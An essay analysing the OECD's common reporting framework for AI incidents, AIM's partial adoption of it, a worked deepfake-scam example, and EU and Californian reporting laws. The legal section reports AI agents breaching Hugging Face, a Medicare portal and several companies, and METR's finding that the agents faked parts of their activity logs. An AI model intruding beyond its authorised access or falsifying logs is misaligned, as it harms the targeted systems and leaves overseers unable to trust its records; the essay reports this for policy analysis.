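Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, explain how the OECD selected the items, which it calls criteria. It began with four existing schemes:

- the OECD's own framework for classifying AI systems, which has 37 criteria;
- the AI Incident Database (AIID), which uses two classification schemes with 70 and 18 criteria;
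- the OECD's portal on product recalls, which describes each recall with 16 criteria;
- AIM, which had 27.

These numbers add up to 168, but the OECD counted 88 candidates, presumably because it merged the ones that overlapped. It kept ten "recurrent" criteria, such as the country and the people affected, each of which appeared in at least three of the four schemes. It then added 19 "complementary" criteria for important details that the ten did not cover.

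The rule for recurrent criteria was clear, but it favoured the OECD's existing practice. Three of the four schemes belong to the OECD, so a criterion could qualify without appearing in AIID, the fourth. The other 19 criteria were a matter of judgement, informed by comments from governments and experts.

The OECD sorted the criteria into eight groups, or dimensions:

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept |
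|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata, such as title and date | 14 | 9 |
| Details of the harm | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |

The technical criteria were cut the most. Only six of the 30 about data, models and tasks remain, including one about training data. This makes the form easier for members of the public to fill in, but engineers will learn less from the completed reports.

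Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- the AI system's link to the incident;
- information about the submitter;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

Submitters describe the AI system's link to the incident by choosing from six categories: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. They can choose several or add their own.

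The date, the country, and the names of the AI system and its developer are all optional, so victims can report a harm even if they cannot identify the product. But two people could also file valid reports of the same event without giving the facts AIM would need to match the reports.

The severity scale has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. AIM's original labels put nearly every incident in a single non-physical class. The five-level scale improves on them because financial or psychological harm can now count as serious. But the framework sets no numerical thresholds, so two submitters could rate the same loss differently. An optional criterion for the amount of harm, such as deaths, injuries or money lost, would often be more informative.

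The framework defines a data format but imposes no legal duty. Governments can use it for voluntary or compulsory reporting, and can make more of the criteria mandatory. The OECD intends it to complement national rules.

### What AIM has adopted so far

The OECD wants to use AIM to label incidents from the news with the framework's criteria, and to let anyone submit an incident directly. These open submissions would test the framework in practice. People could also add information to existing records, which would help because AIM currently does not rewrite a record after creating it.

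By September 2026, visitors to the OECD's site could filter records by business function, the AI system's task and its level of autonomy. The task and autonomy options match the framework's. The autonomy labels are probably among the least reliable, because news articles often omit how closely a person was supervising the system.

AIM still does not fully match the framework. The framework classifies industries by an international standard, whereas AIM uses its own list, with entries such as "mobility and autonomous vehicles". A national authority that followed the framework would have to convert its industry data before comparing them with AIM's. The site also had no filter for the AI system's link to the incident, although the framework makes that criterion mandatory. Such a filter would be useful for separating incidents in which a product malfunctioned from those in which criminals misused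 one.

Open submission has not started. In early December 2026, 22 months after the framework came out, the OECD still described the process as "currently being developed". It also listed court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities among its next steps. The framework has therefore not been publicly tested in AIM with the kind of report it was mainly written for.

### A worked example: the Brad Pitt scam

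*From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD blog post that introduced the framework, opens with the case of a scammer who used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince a woman that she was in contact with the actor Brad Pitt. The scammer's requests for money grew, and she handed over 830,000 euros in total.

The post doesn't include a completed form for this case, but most of the important entries are easy to work out. The first seven rows below are the mandatory criteria.

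| Criterion | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Scammer posing as Brad Pitt takes €830,000 |
| Description | The account above |
| Link to the AI system | Intentional misuse |
| Submitter | A news outlet, entered as the type of source |
| Supporting material | News articles |
| Severity | Incident, or possibly serious incident |
| Type of harm | Economic and psychological |
| Amount of harm | €830,000, one person |
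| Wrongful use | Yes, for fraud |
| People affected | A consumer |
| Task of the AI system | Content generation |
| Action taken | Authorities are trying to recover the money |

The press could also supply the date and country, so a news report can satisfy every mandatory criterion even though the record would not show which AI product the scammer used.

The empty criteria include the system's name and version, its developer, its usage rights, any role the training data or the model played, and the steps to reproduce the incident. "Business function" has no sensible answer, since the scammer was not running an ordinary business.

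No single party could supply all the missing information. The victim has the images, messages and payment records, but probably doesn't know which software made the pictures. The scammer knows, but has good reason not to say. Police might find the software on a seized computer, and the platform where the two communicated may hold account data. The developer could describe the model and its training data, and might recognise its own product's output if somebody sent it the files.

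A report from the victim alone would therefore add evidence of the harm but very little about the technology. A full record would need at least two or three submissions about the same case, and AIM would have to match them.

### Comparison with legal duties to report

Mandatory reporting could in principle fill such gaps, because developers would have to answer. But current laws would do little for the scam victim, since they focus on severe harm and on what developers know.

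The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives its purposes as early warning and accountability. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A company that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

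The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident but is narrower. Damage to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. Only the category for fundamental rights has no severity requirement. The Act's definition also excludes hazards. The European Commission says it seeks alignment with AIM and the common reporting framework, but aligning the forms would not remove this difference in scope.

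California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower still. It gives developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 use essentially the same definition with a 72-hour deadline.

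The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 tested these definitions. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of California's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the higher risk would be the hardest condition to meet, because the breach had caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

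They also noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the news site Mission Local. California officials had by then judged the breach to be below their threshold. METR's finding makes the case for deception much stronger, but it does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that officials may need the facts in a report to decide whether a company has to file one.

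Whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach is also disputed. OpenAI notified the AI Office. But Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to testing because it exempts research. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach met the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines say that such incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this breach, but that the Act may not require reports in future cases.

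The OECD's framework would have left little to dispute about the breach, because its definition of an incident includes harm from the development of AI, and anyone who doubted that the breach had caused harm could have filed it as a hazard. GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, all of which fit the framework's existing definitions.

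But nobody has to use the framework, and the companies' conduct in 2026 gives little reason to rely on voluntary reporting. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

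The framework may be more useful as a template for compulsory reports. Arnold and Llerena say existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The OECD's list would add the system's version, the actions taken and the steps to reproduce the event. It also has a criterion for interactions between several AI systems, whereas critics in Tech Policy Press say the EU's draft guidance assumes a single agent and a single failure. That assumption would not fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part.

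A report that covered all 29 criteria would still leave out facts that regulators wanted in this case. The framework has a field for the date of the first known occurrence, but none for when the developer noticed the problem or told the victim. It also has no fields for how well the developer had secured the test environment or whether there had been earlier warning signs. A developer could include these facts under "additional information", but it could also leave that field blank.

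### Benefits and costs of open submission

The main argument for open submission is that different people know different things. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries. One of their examples is a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, in which most reports came through one central system. Air traffic staff filed only 7% of the reports in the database, but they added information to another 7% that others had filed.

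AIM might benefit in a similar way. Submissions could reveal cases that the press missed, though not harms that nobody notices. They may be more useful for correcting and completing records that came from the news.

The first drawback of direct submissions is that they need more checking. An editor has usually reviewed a newspaper story, but a direct submission may not have been reviewed by anyone. The framework's main safeguards are the mandatory information about the submitter and the supporting material, and a forged screenshot could pass as supporting material. Some false reports would be honest mistakes, but others could be strategic. For example, a company could falsely report a rival's product, or blame "human error" for a fault in its own.

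Asking submitters about their affiliation and their connection to the incident helps editors spot such motives. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, along with tools that make reporting easier. But questions about affiliation could frighten off an employee who wants to report a failure at work. The framework asks for an email address and does not specify who may see it.

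Reluctance to report will probably be a bigger problem than false reports from companies. Wei and Heim explain that systems for learning from failures and systems for punishing them usually need opposite designs, because the prospect of a fine discourages candour. AIM has an advantage because the OECD cannot fine anyone, but a regulator or an opposing lawyer could still read a published record. GovAI proposes trial "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports, but the OECD's member governments would have to grant the legal protection, because the OECD cannot.

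The OECD looks to AIID, with which it already collaborates, as a model for vetting submissions. Perset and colleagues write that AIID's submission and review process can provide "valuable lessons" for AIM, though they do not say what these are. One is surely how much work review takes. AIID's editors have accepted an average of about 0.6 incidents a day. If AIM accepted three submissions a day, only a tenth of the number of incidents it has recently added daily from news, its reviewers would have to approve five times as many as AIID's editors have.

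AIID's experience also suggests that the new channel would be used mainly by civil society. Wei and Heim note that most of AIID's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases lack support from industry and government. The OECD may get more support from governments, because they are its members and helped to write the framework. It has less influence over companies, which hold most of the missing technical details.

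LLMs could do some of the sorting, as they already do for news, by rejecting spam, finding duplicates and pointing out missing fields. They would have much more trouble detecting a coherent report of something that never happened, so a person would sometimes have to contact the submitter or examine the evidence. The OECD does not yet do these checks even for its news records.
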